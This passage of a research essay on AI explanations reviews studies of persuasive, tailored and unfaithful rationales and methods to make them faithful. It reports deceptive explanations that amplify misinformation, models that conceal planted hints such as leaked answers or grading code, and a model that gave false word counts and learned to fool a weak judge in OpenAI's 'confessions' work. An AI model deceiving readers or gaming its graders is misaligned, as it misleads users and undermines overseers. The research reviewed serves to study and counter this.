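Language models usually give their reasons in sentences, which may be more or less persuasive than a list of weights. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written reasons on people doing real work. The researchers didn't fit the reasons to individual readers, so the experiment shows how persuasive an explanation can be without tailoring.

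The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a 2024 health equity competition should advance to the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 228 evaluators to two of three conditions: screening without AI, screening with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and screening with a recommendation and a written rationale.

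Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without AI help. Adding a rationale made no further difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

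The objective criteria here were matters of fact, so an evaluator could look for the answer in the application. Participants guessing a stranger's income in the experiment by Yang and colleagues couldn't look up the answer, although that question also has a right one. This may be why fitted explanations swayed people on an "objective" task in that experiment, while rationales made no difference to objective criteria in this one. Being able to check the answer may protect readers, while the existence of a right answer does little on its own. But checking can't be the only protection, because participants couldn't check the defendants' cases either and still didn't change how often they agreed with the AI.

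Records of evaluators' mouse movements and clicks offer some support for the idea that a rationale can give a critical reader something to test. Evaluators who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they also had a rationale to read. But the researchers didn't assign people to click more, and evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more for that reason.

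Expertise seems to help when it lets people recognise an error. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, reports that non-experts deferred to an AI's advice on diagnosing skin cancer even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught more of its mistakes. A dermatologist can compare the advice with the mark on the skin. An expert judging whether a health project is promising has much less to compare the advice with, which could explain why the experts at MIT Solve were no harder to persuade than anyone else.

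### Compliance without better decisions

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendation more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better. The rationale's persuasiveness and its consistency across the different criteria accounted for much of its influence. There were also signs that rationales led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

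Lane and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluators given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than those given no AI help. A newer version of the paper, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for those given recommendations without reasons. Both versions report that adding reasons increased compliance without improving decisions, so that result is safer to rely on.

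The newer version also reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives, meaning entries that evaluators rejected but an independent expert panel thought should advance. An overall accuracy score can hide this increase. Suppose the panel would advance 40 of 100 entries. One group of evaluators wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly advances 15, while another wrongly rejects 18 and wrongly advances 7. Both groups match the panel on 75 entries, but the second rejects almost half of the entries the panel would advance, compared with a quarter for the first.

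The panel's opinion doesn't prove that an entry would have succeeded, so some of the "errors" may have been sensible judgements. But it gives all three conditions the same standard, which the comparison needs.

Wright reports that the researchers attribute the result to evaluators accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. This fits with the 12-point effect appearing only on subjective criteria, where checking was hardest. When a human reviewer is there to catch an AI's mistakes, an explanation that makes the AI harder to overrule weakens that safeguard, even if every sentence in the explanation is reasonable.

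Lane and colleagues treat the rationales as plausible narratives that fit GPT-4's output, rather than as descriptions of how it reached its recommendations. The experiment therefore can't show how evaluators would have responded to faithful rationales. If GPT-4 had accurately described a weak basis for rejecting an entry, evaluators might have overruled it more often, and an explanation should make that easier.

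### Explanations for wrong answers

Convincing reasons can also raise people's confidence in a wrong answer. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles with help from a language model. They tended to side with its explanations, and their confidence rose even when its label differed from the reference label. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article influenced decisions more. Participants' political leanings had little effect on their decisions, although clarity and agreement with their own views affected how they perceived the AI. As in the defendants' cases, how people feel about an explanation may not match what they do after reading it.

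Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people to judge news headlines before and after an AI called each one true or false, with or without giving reasons (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation*, 2024). Deceptive explanations, which were designed to mislead, changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines, and doubt about true ones, more than an incorrect label alone did. The version published in 2025 at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction kept these main findings.

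Readers' one defence was logic. They found explanations less credible, and fewer of them were persuaded, when the reasons didn't support the conclusion. This would help against a clumsy fitted explanation, such as a letter that refuses a loan because the applicant has been a loyal customer, but not against the letter about debt, whose reasoning is logical.

### How accurate must an explanation be?

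In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 200 people could predict what an AI would do next, and varied how correct the explanations were. Neither experiment with written explanations measured such predictions. Participants saw artificial data that changed over time, with an explanation highlighting the parts a simulated AI had supposedly used, and then predicted the AI's decisions. The patterns were invented, so nobody could rely on common sense or prior knowledge.

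| Correctness of the explanations | Accuracy of people's predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | Baseline, with only some participants well above chance |
| 85% | No conclusive difference from the baseline |
| 70% | Lower than the baseline |
| 55% | Lower than the baseline, but no lower than at 70% |

Incorrect explanations lowered average accuracy because fewer people worked out what the AI was doing, not because everyone predicted slightly worse. Suppose 40 per cent of participants discover the pattern and predict correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the rest guess between two options. Average accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 per cent. If poorer explanations halve the share who discover the pattern, the average falls only to 58 per cent, so a modest drop in average accuracy can reflect a large drop in the number of people who understand the AI.

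This could also explain why accuracy stopped falling at 70 per cent. Once an explanation is so poor that most people can't find the pattern, making it worse will confuse few others. Many participants did badly even with fully correct explanations, so the experiment had limited room to detect a further drop.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of it were related to how well they predicted the AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. Some people also predicted the decisions accurately but wrongly described the pattern the AI used. Baer and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory. The first is a particular concern for fitted explanations, because readers who recognise their own criteria may feel that they understand the AI, and that feeling is not informative when the explanation is partly wrong.

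Together, the inconclusive result at 85 per cent and the result for dating raise the possibility that a small adjustment could change decisions but be too small to show up in a test of understanding. In the example of the couple, a blend of α = 0.25 moves one-eighth of the total weight to the wrong factor and leaves 87.5 per cent where it should be. This figure can't be matched directly with the 85 per cent, because Baer and colleagues used a different measure and people know far more about dating than about artificial data. Researchers could test the possibility by asking the same participants to make their own decision in some cases and to predict the AI's in others.

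### Does the explanation fit at all?

All this assumes that the system can fit its explanations to the reader. Yang and colleagues could calculate the fit after watching each participant make decisions. A language model writing for a type of reader may fail to match that reader's level. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of answers to "why" questions, asked people to judge explanations that GPT-4 had written for readers at elementary school, high school or graduate school. The explanations matched the intended level only half the time, compared with about a third for picking one of the three levels at random. Explanations that ordinary people had put together matched 79 per cent of the time.

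GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do much better. The result also concerns only how well a model matches an explanation's level to its reader. A model might misjudge how much chemistry a reader knows and still easily flatter that reader's politics. Poor fit protects readers from being steered only if models are also bad at fitting their reasons to the reader.

It also makes experiments on written explanations harder to interpret. If an explanation intended for beginners has no effect on them, tailoring may not work, or the model may not have written for beginners. Researchers need to check that readers can tell the versions apart before drawing conclusions from how readers respond.

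### What people want to know

After the main task, Yang and colleagues told participants that the explanations had been aligned with their own criteria and asked whether this was acceptable. For the defendants' cases, 71.8 per cent disagreed with the practice. People were more tolerant of it in subjective or low-stakes settings.

Yet participants had rated the AI higher on these same cases when it gave fitted explanations and they didn't know about the adjustment, so their earlier satisfaction can't count as consent.

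Participants wanted to be told about the adjustment even in settings where they accepted it. For the high-stakes task, 95.2 per cent said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7 per cent said it should be mandatory. Yang and colleagues conclude that acceptance doesn't justify concealment, and that people also need a way to verify what they read.

Verification matters because a short notice may achieve little. The senators told their constituents exactly how they had voted, and many readers still got the vote wrong. A line such as "we have adjusted this explanation to reflect your priorities" would reveal even less, because it would omit the AI's own priorities.

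With the blended weights, a full disclosure would let the reader undo the adjustment:

AI's weights = (shown weights − α × user's weights) / (1 − α)

For looks in the dating example, this gives (0.475 − 0.75 × 0.6) / 0.25 = 0.1, which is the AI's true weight. The method requires the exact value of α and the weights the system inferred for the user, and it is sensitive to rounding. If the screen shows 0.48 instead of 0.475, the result is 0.12. The method fails at α = 1 because the explanation then contains only the user's weights. Printing the AI's own weights beside the adjusted ones would be much simpler and let the user see that looks had hardly counted.

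## Can an explanation be adapted to its audience and stay faithful?

A list of an AI's true weights is faithful, but it may not answer the reader's question. *Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who read the same chart of feature attributions carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything.

In the loan example, the applicant might ask what would get the next application approved, while a regulator might ask whether the lender penalises people for where they live. The lender can tell the applicant how the formula assigns points for missed payments and time in the job, and can show the regulator that the formula has no entry for an address, which the applicant may not need to know. Both answers are faithful to the same formula, even though they share almost no content.

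*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argued that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and it sorted people by their roles in relation to the system. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things.

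Adapting an explanation to a reader's question is different from adapting it to what the reader already believes. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) adapted mostly to beliefs. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fake online reviews, then had a language model explain a fake-review detector's verdicts using the cues those people had mentioned, such as whether the emotion in a review seems plausible. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations had advantages over highlighting the words that had influenced the detector in understandability, trust and persuasiveness. Naveed and colleagues object that highlighted words tend to reflect statistical correlations the detector has learned rather than cues people find meaningful. But if the detector relies on those correlations, an explanation about emotion describes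 how a person would have judged the review. Participants rated six qualities of the explanations, which did not include whether they matched the detector's reasons.

Two proposals aim to serve several readers without giving them conflicting accounts. Zhu and colleagues call theirs "shared evidence with audience-specific views". *Explanation for Whom?* recommends a single record over separate documents for each audience. The record would hold a labelled answer to each legitimate question, all drawn from the same decision, and would show where the answers differ. With a single record, a reader can see what others have been told. Neither proposal comes with evidence that it works in practice.

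### Fixing the evidence before anyone writes

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built and tested XstrAI, a system of the first kind. They trained one model to predict diabetes and another to predict stroke. XstrAI uses five steps to explain each prediction to a patient, a clinician and a data scientist.

1. A feature-attribution method called SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, so that each gets a positive or negative contribution.
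2. The system locks the prediction, the inputs and their contributions in a card, which is the same for every audience.
3. A language model called the Framer plans the explanation for one audience, including the order of the factors, the tone and any cautions.
4. A second one, the Narrator, writes the explanation from the card and the plan.
5. A third, the Reviewer, compares the text with the card and can send it back up to twice.

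In one stroke case, the Narrator listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against it. The Reviewer detected the error, scored the text 2 out of 5 and sent it back.

The adaptation itself worked well. Three outside language models read the explanations of 208 cases and matched every explanation to its intended audience. They ranked XstrAI first of 14 systems for patients and clinicians, and third for data scientists, behind two systems that used a single prompt. Fifteen people, five for each audience, also rated some of the explanations. Clinicians gave them 4.1 out of 5 for trust, and lay people standing in for patients gave them 3.0.

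To check accuracy, the researchers had another model extract the direction and order of the factors from each explanation, then compared these with the card. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how far, on average, factors a patient might be able to change, such as body mass index, moved up the list.

| Explanation | Direction matches | Order matches | Places moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
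| XstrAI, for clinicians | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.004 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.622 |
| Single prompt, for patients (two models) | 0.991 and 0.992 | 0.891 and 0.961 | Not reported |

Musicco and colleagues say that the new order for patients is intentional, and that adapting an explanation to its audience may legitimately reshape it. Whether this reshaping is selection or distortion depends on what the text claims. Suppose a model estimates the chance of diabetes at 40 per cent for the average person and 75 per cent for one patient. The patient's age adds 20 percentage points, family history adds 12 and body mass index adds 6, while blood pressure subtracts 3.

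A letter can truthfully tell a patient, "Of the things you may be able to change, body mass index counted most," which answers a question that patients ask. Writing "The model flagged you mainly because of your body mass index" replaces the main reason with one the patient may be able to change. A letter that simply lists body mass index first falls between the two, because many readers will assume that the first item mattered most. A patient who loses weight may then expect the flag to disappear, but taking away those 6 points would still leave an estimate of 69 per cent.

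XstrAI's rules make that ambiguity harder to avoid. They forbid lifestyle advice, so an explanation can list body mass index first but can say little about why it is there. Labelled answers like those *Explanation for Whom?* proposes would help. One heading could cover what most affected the prediction, and another what the patient may be able to change.

The lower score for direction is more serious, and the paper doesn't discuss it. Whatever a patient asks, it is wrong to say that a factor raised the estimate when the factor lowered it. Some of the shortfall may be due to vagueness, because the patient versions leave out all the measured values, and a phrase like "the model also considered your blood pressure" doesn't indicate whether blood pressure raised or lowered the estimate. Still, single prompts produced explanations for patients that scored 0.99 with the same extraction method,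 so it is possible to write for patients without losing this much accuracy.

Locking the card also doesn't correct any errors on it. The contributions on it are SHAP estimates, and a writer who follows them exactly will repeat any errors they contain.

### Training a model to name what changed its answer

A language model that explains its own answer has no card to work from. Researchers have tried training models to identify and mention the real influences on their answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, the source of the story about Jordan, describes a way to do this with rewards.

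The researchers add a word or somebody's opinion to a question and record whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer to the altered question. Let I be 1 if the addition changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the addition and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

The hidden-influence test counts only omissions, but this reward also penalises an explanation for naming something that made no difference, as the lender's letter about debt did. The additions changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would get only half the possible reward.

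The researchers scored the results by the correlation between I and M, which started near zero. After training with inserted words, it reached 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. When the additions were opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, it reached 0.664 and 0.607. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means the explanation treats the addition correctly in (1 + 0.664)/2, or 83 per cent, of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

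The paper reports exactly the same pair of figures for opinions as for a different kind of training, so one pair may be a copying error. In that other training, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. They became much better at detecting this influence, but in their written explanations they still tended to say that the addition hadn't mattered.

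Another problem is that the researchers recorded before training which additions mattered, and didn't update those records. Training changes a model, so an addition that used to change its answer may stop doing so. The paper acknowledges that some of the gain could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old records.

The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on inserted words, but training on opinions didn't help it with inserted words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model used by the public will be exposed to many influences that its training didn't cover.

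This reward is useful for tailored explanations because it doesn't depend on the reader. A developer could name a different reader in each training example and keep the reward the same, so a model would earn no extra reward by giving an applicant one reason and an auditor another. The study didn't try this. It did find that trained models wrote shorter explanations, which gave them fewer chances to mention something wrongly but could leave a reader without useful context.

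### Learning in one style and explaining in another

Different audiences may also need different kinds of explanation. An auditor might want a list of the factors that mattered, while a rejected applicant wants to know what would have reversed the decision. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training a model to give one kind of explanation faithfully also makes its other kinds more faithful.

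They first needed examples of good explanations. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time and measured

influence of a word = probability of the answer with the word − probability without it.

Suppose a model classifies the sentence "I hate waking up early" as negative. If blanking out "hate" lowers the probability of that answer from 0.95 to 0.40, and blanking out "early" lowers it only to 0.93, the words' influences are 0.55 and 0.02. (These probabilities are invented.) The researchers then trained the model to explain its answer in one of three styles: naming the most influential word, blanking it out, or replacing it to reverse the answer.

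An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three explanation styles. When the larger model judged the sentiment of short posts, the share rose from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent for explanations that named a word and from 30.3 to 59.5 per cent for those that replaced one.

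The maximum rate is well below 100 per cent, because the other words often supported the same answer. Even blanking out the word with the most measured influence changed this model's answer only 30.4 per cent of the time. At 25.5 per cent, the trained model was therefore fairly close to the examples it had learned from.

Training in one style generally helped with the others. A model that had learned only to name important words also got better at editing a sentence to reverse its answer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants faithful explanations in several forms. Transfer to new tasks was reliable only for naming words, and the gains were small. After training on sentiment, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points at explaining whether one sentence followed from another, and by 4.4 points at explaining the topics of news stories. The models were based on Llama 2, which is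 now old, and most of the explanations were a single word long, so the results may not apply to something like a letter to a patient.

### Steering the explanation as the model writes it

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, improved explanations without any training. Their method starts once the model has answered. It traces the answer back through the network and gives each word of the question a relevance score. As the model writes its explanation, the method then directs more of its attention to the words that mattered for the answer. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. For each word i of the question,

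new attention = old attention + α × relevance of word i,

where α sets the strength. If α is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the text becomes repetitive. The researchers used the highest value that kept the text readable, and made the change in only three of the model's layers.

They tested this with planted hints that had changed the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that acknowledged relying on the hint. For the first two columns of figures, the researchers asked only for the reasons behind the choice. For the last, they asked for the true reason and told the model to list any outside hints separately.

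| Hint | Simple question | Simple question, with steering | Question about hints, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without permission | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Answer in data tags | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| An expert's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 |

Steering helped with every hint, but a more specific question helped more with three of the four. Combining the two gave the highest rates. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were less consistent. Steering raised its rates too, but the more specific question clearly helped only with the expert-opinion hint.

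Two people can get different accounts of the same answer even if the model doesn't try to suit them, because they may ask different questions. An auditor knows to ask about outside influences, whereas an applicant will probably just ask why. A developer could reduce this difference by having the model answer the auditor's question for everyone and adapt only the wording.

Alon and colleagues also varied who had supplied the hint. When the hint had changed the answer, Llama's explanations acknowledged it 21.2 per cent of the time if it came from a Stanford professor and 2.3 per cent if it came from a taxi driver. Steering raised these figures to 43.8 and 13.0 per cent. The ratio between them fell from about nine to about three, but the gap grew from 19 to 31 percentage points, so whether steering reduced the bias depends on which measure is used. The explanations seem more likely to include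 reasons that sound respectable, and a professor's hint sounds more respectable than a taxi driver's. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

### Rules and a separate honest report

A developer can also write rules about what explanations may say. The CFPB's rule on credit refusals works partly because a lender can look up which factors its formula scored. Rules about emphasis are harder to enforce. XstrAI's Reviewer was instructed to ensure that explanations preserved the direction and relative size of each contribution, yet many explanations for patients still didn't match the card. The Reviewer also had to enforce suitable language for patients and a ban on medical advice. When several rules apply to one text, a writer can satisfy some by neglecting others.

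OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this conflict. Training rewards a model's main answer for many things, including correctness, style and what users tend to prefer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, that is rewarded only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

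The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were false. In its confession, the model reported that the letter didn't meet the requirement.

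OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare rewarding a model's confessions for honesty alone to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep whatever it gained from misbehaving. They think this reward is harder to exploit than the usual kind, which mixes honesty with other goals. In an experiment that supports their view, they deliberately used a weak judge. The model's main answers got worse as it learned to fool the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them.

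Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. How good that result is depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the figure is a share of all cases, the model failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations if it broke its instructions in half the cases, and 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI says most of the failures came from genuine confusion, and calls the work a proof of concept.

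A confession isn't written to please a customer or patient, which makes it a promising source for explanations written for them. However, it reports whether an answer followed the rules, not what caused it. If a model refused a loan and falsely gave the applicant's debt as the reason, a confession would expose this only if the goals it had to assess included being truthful about reasons. Developers could add that goal, along with a rule against creating a false impression through emphasis. OpenAI's tests covered scheming, cheating, disobeyed instructions and invented facts, so they don't show how well a model would judge whether its own emphasis was misleading.

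### Comparing the accounts

Even with these methods, the explanations people actually receive still need to be checked. A simple check is to collect the accounts that different audiences get of one decision and see whether a single set of causes could make them all true. Suppose the lender sent five accounts of the refusal. The penalties totalled 60 points: 40 for missed payments, 15 for the short time in the job and 5 for debt.

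| Reader | What the account says | Conflicts with the formula? | Share of the penalty points it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The full table | No | 100% |
| Applicant | Missed payments and a short time in the job | No | 92% |
| Risk committee | Mainly missed payments, but also debt | No | 75% |
| Branch manager | Mainly debt | Yes | 8% |
| Customer-relations team | Refused, though we value many years of custom | No | 0% |

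Without seeing the formula, the branch manager and the risk committee can tell that at least one of the accounts they were given is wrong, because debt and missed payments can't both have been the main reason. Agreement would show much less, because all five accounts could have blamed the debt whether or not it was the main reason. The applicant and the risk committee also heard different reasons, but these are compatible, because each account leaves out something the other includes.

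Anyone can look for contradictions of this kind in a chatbot's explanations by returning to a saved answer and asking about it as different readers, as in the direct test. Each reader's question must be asked several times, because a false reason may appear only occasionally. If a model gives a certain reader a false reason one time in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once is 41 per cent in 5 attempts and 88 per cent in 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

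Finding out which account is wrong also requires measuring how much each fact mattered, as the direct test does. The last column of the table then shows omissions that a search for contradictions misses. The customer-relations account is true and compatible with the auditor's, but it names nothing that counted against the applicant. A low share is a fault in an account meant to explain why the lender refused, but not in one for the regulator who asks about addresses and doesn't need a list of penalties.

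Even an account that names the right causes can mislead through order and emphasis, so the last step of the check should be to question readers. After each group has read its own account, the tester asks them all the same question, such as whether the lender would have approved the loan without the debt. Under the formula, it would not have. People who read the customer-relations account can't know this, and should say they don't know. If many of them confidently answer yes, the account has misled them. Questioning readers exposed the problem with the senators' letters, which a search for contradictions would probably have missed.
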